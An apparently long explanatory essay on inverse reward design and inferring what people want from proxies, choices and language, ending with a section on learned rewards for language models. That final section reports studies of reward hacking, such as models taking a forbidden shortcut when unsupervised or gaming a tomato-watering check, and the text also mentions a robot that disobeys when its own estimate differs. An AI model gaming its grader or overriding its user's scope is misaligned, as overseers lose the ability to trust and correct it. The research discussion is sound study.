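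They also argue for the noisily rational formula. Suppose a person accepts an average loss of ε points compared with her best option. Of all the patterns of choice with that average loss, the noisily rational one has the highest entropy, so it assumes nothing more about her. With two options 1 point apart, β = 1 corresponds to an average loss of 0.27 points. This is a good reason to use the formula when we know nothing else about the person, but we often know more, for example that shoppers overlook things.

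### Combining evidence

Each kind of behaviour has a probability under each candidate reward, so a robot can combine the evidence by multiplying these probabilities. In one of the paper's simulated examples, a designer writes a proxy reward that makes a robot arm move well in two training environments. Many candidate rewards would have produced the same movements there, but some would send the arm too close to a person elsewhere. The designer then improves one trajectory and compares two others. The remaining candidates all lead to the right behaviour in the two test environments as well.

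A robot can also choose which kind of evidence to request. In simulations on coloured grids, demonstrations were more useful at the start, when the robot had little information, and comparisons were more useful later for fine-tuning.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that each piece of evidence is independent once the true reward is fixed. This fails when a person can choose *how* to intervene, because that choice is evidence too. In the lava example, suppose she could also have nudged the robot onto a route with only one lava square. That route is worth 3 points if the penalty is mild and −1 if it is harsh. If she still presses the switch, the probability of the harsh penalty rises to 83% instead of 78%, since a person who thought lava was only a nuisance would probably have used the nudge. (This treats her decision as a single choice among three options. Jeon and colleagues use two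 stages, in which she picks a type of feedback and then a particular piece of feedback.)

In their simulations, robots learned more when they took account of the types of feedback the person had rejected, but only if the person had considered those alternatives. When the simulated person picked the type of feedback at random, a robot that treated the choice as informative ended up with badly distorted beliefs. They advise against treating the choice as informative when people seem to pick at random.

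### When the robot guesses the options wrongly

In a comparison, the robot supplies the options, but for most other behaviour it has to guess which options the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) illustrates the danger of a wrong guess with a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy wrapping because she never notices the cheaper packet beside it.

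Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to her preferring the cheap packet by 2 points and her preferring the flashy one by 2 points. If it assumes she saw both packets, then with β = 1 her purchase of the flashy one raises the probability that she prefers it to 88%. But if she saw only the flashy packet, she would have bought it whatever her tastes, and the robot should have stayed at 50%.

A robot that guesses wrongly which options a person had can even infer the opposite of what she wants. Suppose Alice is steering a robot and can find only two routes, one with 5 squares of lava and one with 6. She takes the one with 5. If the robot knows her options but doesn't know whether lava is worth −1 or +1 to her, it correctly infers, with 73% probability, that she dislikes it. If the robot instead believes her options were routes with 5, 2 and 1 squares, she seems to have chosen the one with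 the most lava, and the robot becomes 99% sure that she likes it.

Freedman and colleagues found the same reversal in grids with lava. They simulated a person and a robot with different sets of options and measured how much true reward the robot lost compared with one that knew the person's real options. The median loss was zero for every type of mismatch, because the robot's beliefs usually didn't shift enough to change its route. The average loss was 2.06 when the person and the robot each had options the other lacked and only the robot considered the best option. For the other types, it was 0.23 or less. The worst single loss was 24.7.

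They suggest that robots should err on the side of assuming too many options, which makes the reversal less likely. This is sensible protection against the worst case, but it doesn't help with the peanuts, where assuming too many options was the mistake. The robot made the same mistake in another of their experiments. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the square marked "goal", as people tend to, but the robot assumed the person could also choose a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The person's best available route crossed lava, and the robot drew badly wrong conclusions from it.

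One kind of error is at least easy to detect. If a person does something the robot had classed as impossible, the robot can infer that its set of options is wrong and fall back on a safe default.

### Instructions and descriptions

Language fits the general scheme, but the last row of the table treats every sentence as a request for particular behaviour. People also say things like "I can't stand overnight flights", which may not help with the present choice. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) explains both kinds of sentence with the single assumption that a speaker chooses her words to improve the listener's choices, now and later.

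In the example, a guide advises tourists who pick mushrooms. A green mushroom is worth +2, a red one 0 and a blue one −2. Spots add 1, stripes subtract 1 and a solid colour adds nothing. There are nine kinds of mushroom, and each patch contains three of them. The guide sees only the first patch. She can give an *instruction*, which names a mushroom to take, or a *description*, which states what one feature is worth. If a tourist can't find the mushroom named in an instruction, he picks one at random.

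The number of patches a tourist will visit is the *horizon*, H. The guide values each message at

(1/H) × (expected reward in this patch) + (1 − 1/H) × (expected reward in an average later patch)

In this example, the first patch has a spotted red mushroom (+1), a solid red one (0) and a solid blue one (−2). The table shows the average reward per patch after each of three messages, for a tourist who takes the words literally and chooses with β = 3.

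| Message | This patch | Later patch | H = 1 | H = 2 | H = 4 | H = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| "Blue is worth −2" | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| "Green is worth +2" | −0.33 | 1.28 | −0.33 | 0.47 | 0.87 | 1.12 |

The instruction is best for a tourist who visits only this patch. It helps little in later patches, because only a third of them contain a spotted red mushroom. If the tourist visits two patches, "Blue is worth −2" is the best of the three, since it rules out one of the mushrooms here and many elsewhere. If the tourist visits four or more, the guide does best by talking about green, although this patch has nothing green in it.

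Sumers and colleagues found the same pattern across all 84 possible patches. Instructions were better at a horizon of 1, and descriptions were better at longer ones. Instructions become more valuable as patches get bigger, because mentioning one feature is less likely to single out the best mushroom.

Inverse reward design would ignore Alice's −100 for lava if her training map had no lava. Under this speaker model, the robot assumes that she is also thinking about places she can't see, so it treats the number as evidence. She can then warn it about lava before it encounters any, as a guide can warn a tourist about a poisonous mushroom before he finds one.

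### Inferring how far ahead the speaker is thinking

A listener usually doesn't know the speaker's horizon, and a wrong guess can do harm. In simulations for a shorter paper, Sumers and colleagues tested a tourist who assumed the guide was thinking about many patches when she was thinking only about the first. He read too much into her words and did worse in later patches than a tourist who took them literally.

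The remedy is to infer the horizon along with the reward:

P(w | message, patch) ∝ P(w) × the sum over H of P(H) × P(message | w, patch, H)

The type of message helps the listener infer the horizon because people with short horizons tend to give instructions. Suppose the three messages in the table are the only ones available, the guide is noisily rational with β = 3, and horizons of 1 and 4 are equally likely. Given the true mushroom values, she would choose the instruction 81% of the time if H = 1 and 12% of the time if H = 4. Hearing it raises the probability of the short horizon from 50% to 87%. The listener in the formula doesn't know the values, so he repeats this calculation for every candidate reward. He then generalises more cautiously to other patches from an instruction than from a description.

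To test the model on people, Sumers and colleagues taught participants the mushroom values and asked each to advise 28 tourists by choosing messages from menus. Each tourist would visit one, two or four patches. After excluding participants who failed the checks, the researchers had 2,772 messages from 99 people. Nearly everyone used both instructions and descriptions, favouring instructions for tourists visiting one patch and descriptions for the rest.

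The researchers then gave these messages to several simulated listeners and measured each listener's average reward in later patches. They also measured the total regret of a learner that started with the listener's conclusions and then picked 25 mushrooms by trial and error.

| Listener | Reward in later patches | Regret over 25 picks |
|---|---|---|
| No message | Not applicable | 12.14 |
| Takes the message literally | 0.79 | 10.23 |
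| Assumes H = 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Assumes H = 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Knows the true horizon | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Infers the horizon | 0.94 | 9.55 |

For later patches, inferring the horizon worked slightly better than knowing it, presumably because participants didn't follow the tourists' itineraries as strictly as the model assumes. The researchers chose β = 3 because it gave good results on these same messages. This probably inflates the listeners' scores a little, but any value from 2 to 10 gave similar scores.

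Compared with the literal listener, interpreting an instruction in light of the speaker's aims raised the reward in later patches by 0.42 on average, while interpreting a description this way lowered it by 0.07. Descriptions did worse because the listener in the model expects speakers to exaggerate. For the patch in the example, telling a two-patch tourist that spots are worth +2 would earn him 0.81 a patch, compared with 0.69 for the true value of +1, because he acts more decisively on a bigger number. A listener who expects this gives some weight to values other than the one he hears. But participants almost always told the truth, even when a false message would have earned the tourist more. The literal listener was therefore right to take descriptions at face value, and a better model of the speaker would include honesty as well as usefulness.

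### Free speech about flights

Language chosen from a menu is much tidier than ordinary language. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) studied what people type when their wording is unrestricted. In their example, a customer says "I'd like the JetBlue flight", and that flight is expensive. A booking assistant that considered only her choice might infer that she likes expensive flights. Her words suggest that she chose the flight for the airline and may still prefer to pay less.

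Their model gives each sentence two possible sources:

P(sentence | w, flights) = α × P(sentence picks out the best flight) + (1 − α) × P(sentence describes w)

The weight α represents how "nearsighted" the speaker is. Lin and colleagues set it to 0.5 for every speaker, whereas Sumers and colleagues infer the horizon from each message.

Pairs of people played an online game as customer and assistant. The customer received a random set of preferences over eight features, such as price, airline and number of stops, and described the flight she wanted from a set of three. In later rounds with new flights, the assistant could guess her choice or ask for another description, and the pair scored more if the assistant guessed correctly without asking. The 813 games produced 2,568 messages. Some messages only identified a flight in the current set, such as "i like the flight that is $64", while others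 tried to list every preference at once.

The researchers tested the model on the 91 most successful games. After each message, it predicted the customer's favourite in 1,000 new sets of three flights, where random guessing would be right a third of the time. A version that learned only from which flight she meant was right 52.8% of the time, and one that used her words only as a description of her preferences was right 57.8% of the time. Combining the two gave 59.1%. A model given three of the eight preferences exactly, and no information about the others, scored 60.2%.

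Combining people's wording with the flights they pick gives a small but statistically significant gain. Early in a game, the wording helps most because people mention what they care about most. Later they tend to repeat themselves, but each new flight they pick still provides information about the features they haven't mentioned.

Much of the remaining difficulty is in telling the two kinds of sentence apart. "I like the cheap JetBlue flight" could express a lasting taste for JetBlue or merely identify a flight. If the model had correctly selected whether to rely on the choice or on the description in each round, its accuracy would have risen to 62.9%. These figures come from the pairs who communicated best, so ordinary conversations would probably be harder for the model.

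*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) reuses some of these flight descriptions and has a language model convert them into a structured list of features. The language model only interprets the wording, and a separate preference-learning method uses the list to infer what the customer wants from her choices.

### How companies tell assistants to read requests

Developers of general-purpose assistants publish rules for how the assistant should behave and train it to follow them, rather than using any such separate method to interpret requests. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* tells its models to consider "not just the literal wording of instructions" but also the intent and context behind them, including the user's history where available. If the intent is unclear, the assistant should give an answer that works under several readings or make a safe guess, and it should state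 its assumptions and ask questions where appropriate.

Several of the rules resemble parts of the Berkeley models. The assistant should generally assume that a user's goals are like those of "an average, reasonable human being", which serves as a prior and lets it avoid trivial questions. When doubt remains about a task that affects the outside world, the assistant should make assumptions that are acceptable across the plausible scenarios, which is close to risk-averse planning. For example, if a user asks it to delete old promotional emails, OpenAI wants the assistant to suggest archiving them, so that the user can recover anything removed by mistake.

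The rules also cover mistaken instructions, such as when a user leaves out a "not" or pastes in text without reading it carefully. The assistant should then lean towards asking for confirmation before it does anything potentially harmful. But the Spec warns against asking too often, because people may start to approve the requests automatically. Models of information gain leave out this effect if they assume that people answer the twentieth question as carefully as the first.

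The biggest difference is how far an assistant may act on what it infers. For longer tasks, the Spec requires an agreed *scope of autonomy* covering the permitted goals, the acceptable side effects and the points at which the assistant must stop and ask. An assistant booking a business trip might first confirm the dates, the hotel area and a $4,000 budget. It must then stay within that scope even if exceeding it seems to be in the user's best interest. By contrast, the optimal robot of Milli and colleagues disobeys whenever its own estimate favours another action. Under OpenAI's rule, the assistant can use an inference about the user's wishes to interpret an instruction or propose a change, but not to take on a goal the user never set. For example, it may suggest ways to settle a dispute with a colleague, but it must not message the colleague unasked.

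Training shapes how these assistants respond to a request, and any resemblance to inverse reward design is in the behaviour that the rules describe. The assistants don't explicitly run the Bayesian calculation or keep a probability for each candidate true reward, and nobody has given them a value of β or a list of the other requests a user could have made. An engineer therefore can't inspect a posterior to find out how unsure the assistant was before it acted.

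The rules also don't guarantee the behaviour. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the company's production models don't yet fully follow the Spec, partly because a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. With that post, OpenAI released a small set of test scenarios designed to cover as many of the Spec's rules as possible. It reports broad improvement from older models to newer ones, though a small part of this arises because OpenAI tested the older models against more recent rules.

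Those scenarios measure whether a model complies with the Spec as a whole, so an overall score gives little evidence of how well the model handles an ambiguous request. Success also means something different than in the flight and mushroom studies, where the researchers had assigned the person's preferences and could check whether the listener had inferred them correctly. An assistant can follow every rule about stating assumptions and asking questions and still guess wrongly what a particular user wants.

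## When the robot's model of the person is wrong

All the methods so far depend on a model of the person, and no such model is exactly right. The robot's candidate rewards may not include the true one. The designer may keep making the same mistake when the robot expects random ones. The robot may also be wrong about which situations the designer considered. Any of these errors can lead the robot to conclude that lava is harmless, and more evidence sometimes makes the problem worse.

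### Three ways to misread Alice

Suppose the robot's only sensor measures how green a square is, reading 0 for lava, 1 for dirt and 2 for grass. The robot considers two rewards, both linear in greenness. The first falls by 3 points per unit of green, making dirt worth −1, grass −4 and lava +2. The second rises by 3 points per unit, making dirt worth −1, grass +2 and lava −4. Alice's true weights are −1 for dirt, −4 for grass and −5 for lava, which no linear function of greenness fits.

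On the training map from the first worked example, she chooses the proxy that crosses 6 squares of dirt over the one that crosses 2 of dirt and 2 of grass. With β = 0.5, she would do this 88% of the time under the first candidate and 2% under the second. The robot's confidence that lava is worth +2 therefore rises from 50% to 98%. Each further lawn she keeps the robot off raises that figure, because the only candidate that penalises lava also rewards grass. Risk-averse planning gives little protection, since nearly every reward the robot draws from its posterior favours lava. Milli and colleagues' simulations of missing features produced the same kind of false confidence.

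Now the robot has the right features, and lava is worth either −1 or −5 a square, with equal probability. This time the training map contains lava, but Alice watches only the first three squares of each test run. One route has 2 squares of grass followed by 4 of dirt. The other has 4 squares of dirt followed by 2 of lava. If lava is worth −5, the lava route is 2 points worse overall, but its first three squares look 6 points better, so 95% of the time she chooses the proxy that makes the robot take it. She would choose that proxy just as often if lava were worth −1, so her choice gives no evidence about lava's value.

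A robot that assumes she judges whole routes and makes random errors becomes 78% confident that lava is worth −1. If she makes the same mistake on five such maps, its confidence reaches 99.8%. Random mistakes would tend to cancel out over many maps, but hers all shift the robot's estimate in the same direction.

The last error is a false belief about what Alice tested. Suppose the robot believes that her training map offered a choice between 1 square of dirt with 2 of lava and a detour over 8 squares of dirt. In fact she never thought of lava, and her proxy gives it no weight. On the map the robot imagines, that proxy would have sent it across the lava, so it takes the missing penalty as a sign that she approves of crossing. By the earlier calculation for this map, a designer would usually choose the crossing if lava were worth −1 and the detour if it were worth −5. The robot's confidence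 in −1 therefore rises to 84%, when it should have stayed at 50%. If the alternative were −100 instead of −5, the robot would practically rule it out, and then even a worst-case planner would cross the lava.

The opposite mistake is much less dangerous. A robot that wrongly believes Alice never tested lava remains unsure about it and goes round. A robot that doesn't know what she tested should therefore keep some doubt. Without lava on her map, both proxies lead to the same behaviour, and she picks each half the time. If the robot thinks there is an even chance that the map had lava, the probability of a −100 penalty falls from 50% to 26% instead of to almost nothing, which is still enough to keep a cautious robot off the lava.

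### What people know and plan

In an essay on inverse reinforcement learning, Steinhardt and Evans list three things a robot can get wrong about a person when it learns by watching her: the actions open to her, the information she has, and her long-term plans. For example, someone who walks to a café that has already closed probably wanted a drink, but a robot that assumes she knew it was closed will conclude that she wanted a walk.

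They also worked through a case of procrastination, in which Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last. The robot estimates how much she values finishing, compared with the unpleasantness of the work, and how random her choices are. A fully rational person would do the task on the first day or never, so after six days of waiting the robot is very confident that Alice doesn't care about it. When she finally does the work, the robot attributes the whole sequence to random noise, and its estimate returns roughly to its starting value. A robot that also allows for *hyperbolic discounting*, a tendency to give the present extra weight over all later times, never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

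Long-term plans are even harder to infer. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring work predicts her behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A model that gets her goal right but a few details wrong may be less accurate, so training a robot to predict behaviour can favour the wrong account of what she wants. Steinhardt and Evans suggest giving more weight to the predictions that depend most closely on a person's goals, but someone has to identify those predictions.

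### Can behaviour reveal irrationality?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a robot can't separate a person's wishes from her habits of error using her behaviour alone. This is a problem for the obvious remedy, which is to let the robot learn both. They describe a person as a reward together with a *planner*, which stands for all her rationality and bias and turns the reward into behaviour.

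1. For any reward whatever, some planner turns it into exactly the behaviour the robot observes.
2. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward.
3. The simplest combinations of planner and reward that fit the behaviour include absurd ones.
4. The combination that people would recognise as reasonable is more complex than those.
5. A preference for simple explanations therefore won't select the reasonable one.

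Suppose Alice always walks around lava. Perhaps she dislikes lava and chooses well. She might love lava and always choose the route she likes least. She might want nothing and walk around it anyway, or want only to do whatever she does. All four explanations predict every step she takes. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the robot already knows what she would do in every situation, which would include how she would answer any question, so asking her about lava doesn't settle the matter by itself.

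The first two steps are sound. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour. As a result, whatever the robot does, some reward consistent with the evidence makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

For the third step, they measure the complexity of something by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation of Alice's behaviour can generate that behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself. The absurd explanations add only a few lines to that description. For example, one program lists what she does and gives her a reward of 1 for doing it. Armstrong later said in a talk that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to be ones like "humans are fully rational", which would mean every decision anyone has ever made was the best one available.

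The fourth step is weaker, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. They point out that a reasonable account has to include a lot of detail about bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what counts as rational also vary between cultures, and even within one person. All this makes the reasonable account complex, but human behaviour is complex too, and the reasonable account might still be the shortest way to generate it.

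The problem of reversed preferences doesn't depend on that step. If one account of Alice fits, so does the account that reverses both her reward and her planner, and the reversal takes hardly any extra code. For example, the designer model depends on exp(β w · φ), which stays the same if β and w both change sign. So a designer who hates lava and reliably chooses well is indistinguishable from one who loves it and reliably chooses badly. Inverse reward design avoids this problem only by assuming that β is positive.

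Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People routinely judge what others want and where they go wrong, and these judgments often agree, so people must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. One is that β is positive, which is much safer to assume about a designer who is deliberately trying to make a robot behave well than about a person going about her day. But the robot can't learn from this assumption that Alice watches only three squares of each run. How much more it needs to know about her depends on which errors do real damage.

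### Which errors an inference tolerates

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines how a wrong model of the person affects robots that infer a reward from a complete record of that person's behaviour. It measures the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank all ways of behaving in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in the opposite order. At about 0.5, the two rewards are almost unrelated.

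| What the robot gets wrong | What can happen to the inferred reward |
|---|---|
| How reliable a noisily rational person is (β) | It still ranks all behaviour correctly |
| The pattern of her errors, though the best action is still her most frequent | It still leads to the best behaviour, but may misrank the rest |
| How much she discounts later rewards, even slightly | The difference can reach 0.5 or more |
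| What she thinks her actions lead to, even slightly | The difference can reach 0.5 or more |
| Her perfect rationality | No deviation is safe |

A wrong β is harmless here because it only rescales the inferred weights, as it did for the maximum-likelihood robot that follows orders. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches the same conclusion, provided the rescaled weights stay within the range the robot considers. It also concludes that when a person acts on a slightly mistaken version of her own goal, the reward a robot learns from her behaviour transfers to new environments about as well as the behaviour itself does.

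This reassurance doesn't always hold for inverse reward design. A robot with one proxy reward and a few fixed candidate rewards can't rescale them to compensate for a β that is too high, so it becomes overconfident.

A tiny error about discounting can do a lot of damage. Suppose a candidate reward gives the robot 990 points for entering a certain square and takes away 1,000 when it leaves one step later. If each step counts 0.99 times as much as the one before, the two cancel, so the person's behaviour provides no evidence against this candidate. If the correct factor is 0.98, the penalty is worth only 980, and each visit to the square looks 10 points better than it should. This error grows without limit as the bonus and penalty get larger.

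A mistake about the effects of actions works similarly and is closely related to the mistake about Alice's training map. Skalse and Abate also prove that even a correct model of the person can't guarantee a good reward for an environment that works differently from the one where the robot learned it.

These results show what *can* happen. For instance, Skalse and Abate show that an arbitrarily small change in someone's behaviour can reverse the inferred reward. Their proof uses a person who is almost indifferent to lava. She behaves almost at random whether she faintly likes it or faintly dislikes it, so the robot can easily confuse the two. Skalse and Abate concede that such a person is unlikely and that it would be natural to exclude very weak preferences.

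Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too can construct a disaster: for any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, some person behaves almost exactly as the robot assumes, yet the robot's estimate of her reward is badly wrong. But this person's oddities occur at precisely the actions the robot happened to observe. If her choices respond smoothly to her preferences, the following holds:

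average squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of her behaviour

Here c measures how sharply the person's choices depend on her preferences. Roughly, the condition requires that when someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never leads her to choose vanilla. When the condition holds, a better model of people gives a tighter bound on the error in the inferred reward.

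Hong and colleagues found this pattern in grid worlds and in a lunar landing game, both with simulated biases and with demonstrations from real people. They acknowledge that some simple navigation problems violate the condition. Skalse and Abate object that nobody has shown how often the condition holds, and that two sets of reward weights can be numerically close and still lead to very different behaviour. The objection is fair, but the experiments suggest that, outside the worst case, small errors in the model of the person usually cause only small errors in the inferred reward.

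Larger errors in the robot's model can do more harm. In simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), a robot either knew what kind of irrational person it was watching or assumed she was noisily rational. The harm from the wrong assumption was much greater than any difference between the kinds of irrationality. For example, a robot that knows someone plans only a few steps ahead can learn a lot from her mistakes, but one that doesn't know this will think she chose a poor reward on purpose, when she never saw the better one further away.

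### Evidence about real designers

There is much less evidence about people who write rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left both systematic errors and studies with human designers to later work. Their model implies that a proxy reveals more when few other proxies would have produced the same behaviour. In a study with 80 people, Ratner and colleagues varied how many rewards would produce the desired route on each map. People took longer on maps with few adequate rewards, but the rewards they wrote there led to lower regret on new maps. This fits the model, although the participants were again writing rewards to reproduce a route that the researchers had shown them.

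Booth and colleagues found that experts fitted their rewards to the learning algorithm they were using, and that a reward that suits one algorithm or its settings can fail with another. If the robot uses a different algorithm from Alice's to work out what a proxy reward would have led to, it will be wrong about the behaviour she saw and accepted.

Recent work mostly replaces a fixed β with a more flexible model. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lets the assumed reliability of people who judge language models' answers vary with the context and the answers being judged. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the usual assumption that a person's behaviour stays fixed, and infers a reward while she is still learning. A designer revising her first few proxies is in a similar position. Both approaches address errors that somebody anticipated,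 so a robot also needs a way to handle the others.

### When the evidence conflicts

A conflict between two sources of information about what a person wants is one sign that the robot's model of the person is wrong. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may have mentioned toast to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but give in to temptation. A robot that learns from her words and one that learns from her habits would both be confident about what she wants, and at least one would be wrong.

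The standard method multiplies the probabilities of the two pieces of evidence. Suppose a robot has three candidates for lava and the following probabilities.

| Lava is | Probability of Alice's proxy | Probability of her demonstration | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.9 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 | 3% |
| Fairly bad | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 93% |
| Terrible | 0.0001 | 0.9 | 0.00009 | 3% |

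The robot becomes 93% confident in the one candidate that neither source favours. This would be correct if its models of both sources were right. If one model is wrong, the true reward is probably one of the two candidates at the ends, and the robot has nearly ruled out both. Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the robot to consider a broader range of rewards in this case, keep its options open and ask the person what they want. They set four requirements for that range.

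- **Mixed weights.** If errors affect each feature separately, the true reward may take some weights from one source and the rest from the other. The range should include all such mixtures.
- **Intermediate trade-offs.** If Alice says she wants the shortest flight but usually buys the cheapest, she might want something in between, such as a $2 flight of 5 hours instead of a $1 flight of 9 hours or a $9 flight of 1 hour.
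- **Shared behaviour.** Where both sources lead to the same behaviour, such as using soap on the dishes, the robot should keep to it and not waste a question on it.
- **Balance.** The behaviour that each source leads to should be about equally common, so that a source with bigger numbers doesn't dominate.

Their method, *Multitask Inverse Reward Design* (MIRD), treats the two rewards as if they were good proxies for two different tasks. It produces each sample in three steps:

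1. Draw a random number b between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of trajectories. Each comes from optimising one input reward with probability b, and from optimising the other with probability 1 − b.
3. Use inverse reinforcement learning to find a single reward that explains the whole set.

The third step finds a reward whose behaviour has the same average feature counts as the simulated set. Suppose one input sends the robot round the lava over 8 squares of dirt, and the other sends it across 1 square of dirt and 2 of lava. An even mixture averages 4.5 squares of dirt and 1 of lava. If the true weights are −1 and −5, the two inputs earn −8 and −11, and the mixture earns −9.5. Because the true reward is a weighted sum of the counts, no reward in the range can do worse on average than the worse of the two inputs. (The proof assumes that the robot plans with the same noisy rationality that the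 inference uses.)

A variant of MIRD called MIRD-IF allows mixed weights, which MIRD doesn't, by simulating trajectories from every mixture of the two input rewards instead of only the two inputs. With ten conflicting features, there are 1,024 rewards to simulate. The table compares both methods with three simpler ones.

| Method | Mixed weights | Intermediate trade-offs | Shared behaviour | Balance |
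|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the two rewards | No | No | Only if the inputs agree on all behaviour | No |
| Bell curve around their average | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Pick any mixture at random | Yes | No | Only if every mixture agrees | Yes |
| MIRD | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| MIRD-IF | Yes | Yes | Only if every mixture agrees | Yes |

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested seven methods in a small simulated kitchen. The robot can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast, but it can't reverse any of these steps. It pursues reward but receives a penalty for any action that reduces what it could still achieve under the other rewards in its range. The penalty applies to each action as the robot chooses it rather than to whole plans, so the robot can start on a dish and stop before the step that would remove its other options.

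In one test, the first input gave 3 points for cake and the second gave 3 for toast, while both gave 1 for pasta. MIRD made dough, which is useful for either cake or toast. MIRD-IF left the flour alone because one of its mixtures of the inputs rewards only pasta. Making dough is the right choice if at least one input is right about Alice's favourite dish, but leaving the flour is right if both may be wrong. No method can do both, so the designer has to decide how far to trust the inputs.

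When both inputs favoured cake, the robot made cake under every method except the bell curve, which allowed for the possibility that Alice dislikes cake. In a third test, one source rewarded only cake and the other rewarded only toast, with much smaller reward values for cake. With MIRD and MIRD-IF, the robot was least likely to favour toast just because toast had the larger values, but it sometimes did nothing when it should have made dough.

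MIRD is a reasonable choice when the robot has to act right away, and MIRD-IF is better when it can wait and ask. Neither is ready for a realistic robot, since every sample requires a full run of inverse reinforcement learning, and the researchers didn't test how well the ranges work for choosing questions. Both methods also rely on the sources disagreeing. If Alice's proxy and her demonstration would both send the robot across the lava, MIRD keeps that behaviour because the sources agree on it.

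## Learned rewards and language models

Alice wrote her proxy reward by hand. Developers of large language models usually can't, because nobody knows how to write a formula for a helpful answer. They use an automatic *grader* instead. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, the grader is a *reward model*, a neural network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. Training then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes two alternatives: a second language model that judges answers, and a program that checks results, such as unit tests for code.

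All of these graders are proxies. A reward model reduces many different preferences to one number, and a judge passes on its own biases. A program that checks only the final answer gives a lucky guess with invented reasoning the same score as a valid proof.

### What carries over

Reward models for language models use almost the same assumption about how people choose as inverse reward design does. If a reward model gives two answers the scores r₁ and r₂, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability 1/(1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)). This is the choice probability for a noisily rational chooser with two options and β = 1.

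Missing evidence is also a problem for learned rewards, with the training set taking the place of the training environment. Suppose that in every pair people compared, the more accurate answer was also the longer one. A reward model that scores answers by length then fits their choices as well as one that scores them by accuracy. The two models differ only when the language model starts to pad wrong answers, much as two candidates for Alice's true reward differed only on a map with lava.

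Other parts of the calculation are harder to apply to learned reward models. Inverse reward design assigns probabilities to weights for a few named features, such as grass and lava, but a reward model can have billions of weights, none tied to a named feature. Some researchers avoid this problem by fixing the network's internal description of a text, called an *embedding*, and treating only the weights applied to it as uncertain.

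Planning is a bigger obstacle because the designer model depends on the behaviour that each available proxy would lead to. A computer can find this quickly on Alice's grid, but finding it for a language model requires a separate training run for every grader the developers might have used.

With a learned reward, the designer also mostly no longer chooses the reward function. A fitting procedure produces the reward model from comparisons, and nobody picks it from a list after seeing what each candidate leads to. The natural evidence is therefore the comparisons, not the finished reward model. Developers do sometimes replace a grader after seeing how a trained model behaves, and inverse reward design could in principle interpret that decision. But it would need to know what the rejected graders would have produced, which again requires training runs.

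A developer can therefore keep a posterior over rewards and use it cautiously. But interpreting a proxy reward by the behaviour it led to in training, the step that gave inverse reward design its name, becomes impractical.

### Do models pursue the grader?

Language models can do badly by the designer's standard even on very small tasks. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) made text versions of the nine AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test maps from 2017. On five of the maps, the agent receives a visible reward while the researchers record a hidden one that reflects what the designer wanted. Four language models each played 100 episodes. The prompt gave them the map, their own symbol and the available moves, but not the goal.

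| Map | Model | Visible reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forbidden shortcut that a supervisor punishes only when present | GPT-5-mini | 28.09 | 13.39 |
| A garden with a spot from which all the tomatoes look watered | GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| A boat race | GPT-5-mini | 9.43 | 12.66 |
| A boat race | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.07 | 48.42 |
| A map with a tile that shuts the agent down | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | −1.64 | 41.27 |

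In the first two rows, the visible reward is well above the hidden one, as expected. The boat race result is less clear. GPT-5-mini stepped on and off a single arrow tile, which resembles the CoastRunners boat's behavior, but it earned less visible reward than the model that completed laps. This looks more like poor play than an attempt to maximize the visible reward. The good result in the last row was an accident, because the model mistook the shutdown tile for an object to collect and walked into it.

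Withholding the goal also makes these results hard to interpret. When Çağatan and Zhao told a third model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden reward on the boat race rose from −9.06 to 21.96. The Thinking version still earned more than twice as much without that instruction.

In their more informative experiments, the researchers trained four smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the visible reward. Training raised the visible reward but didn't improve the hidden one and sometimes lowered it. The researchers think the models were competent enough at the start to settle on a rewarding habit before they found a safer one. Larger models, prompts to explore and more randomness didn't fix this. More exploration seems unlikely to help on the supervisor and tomato maps, because nothing the agent receives depends on the hidden reward. The agent would have to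 infer what the map's designer probably wanted.

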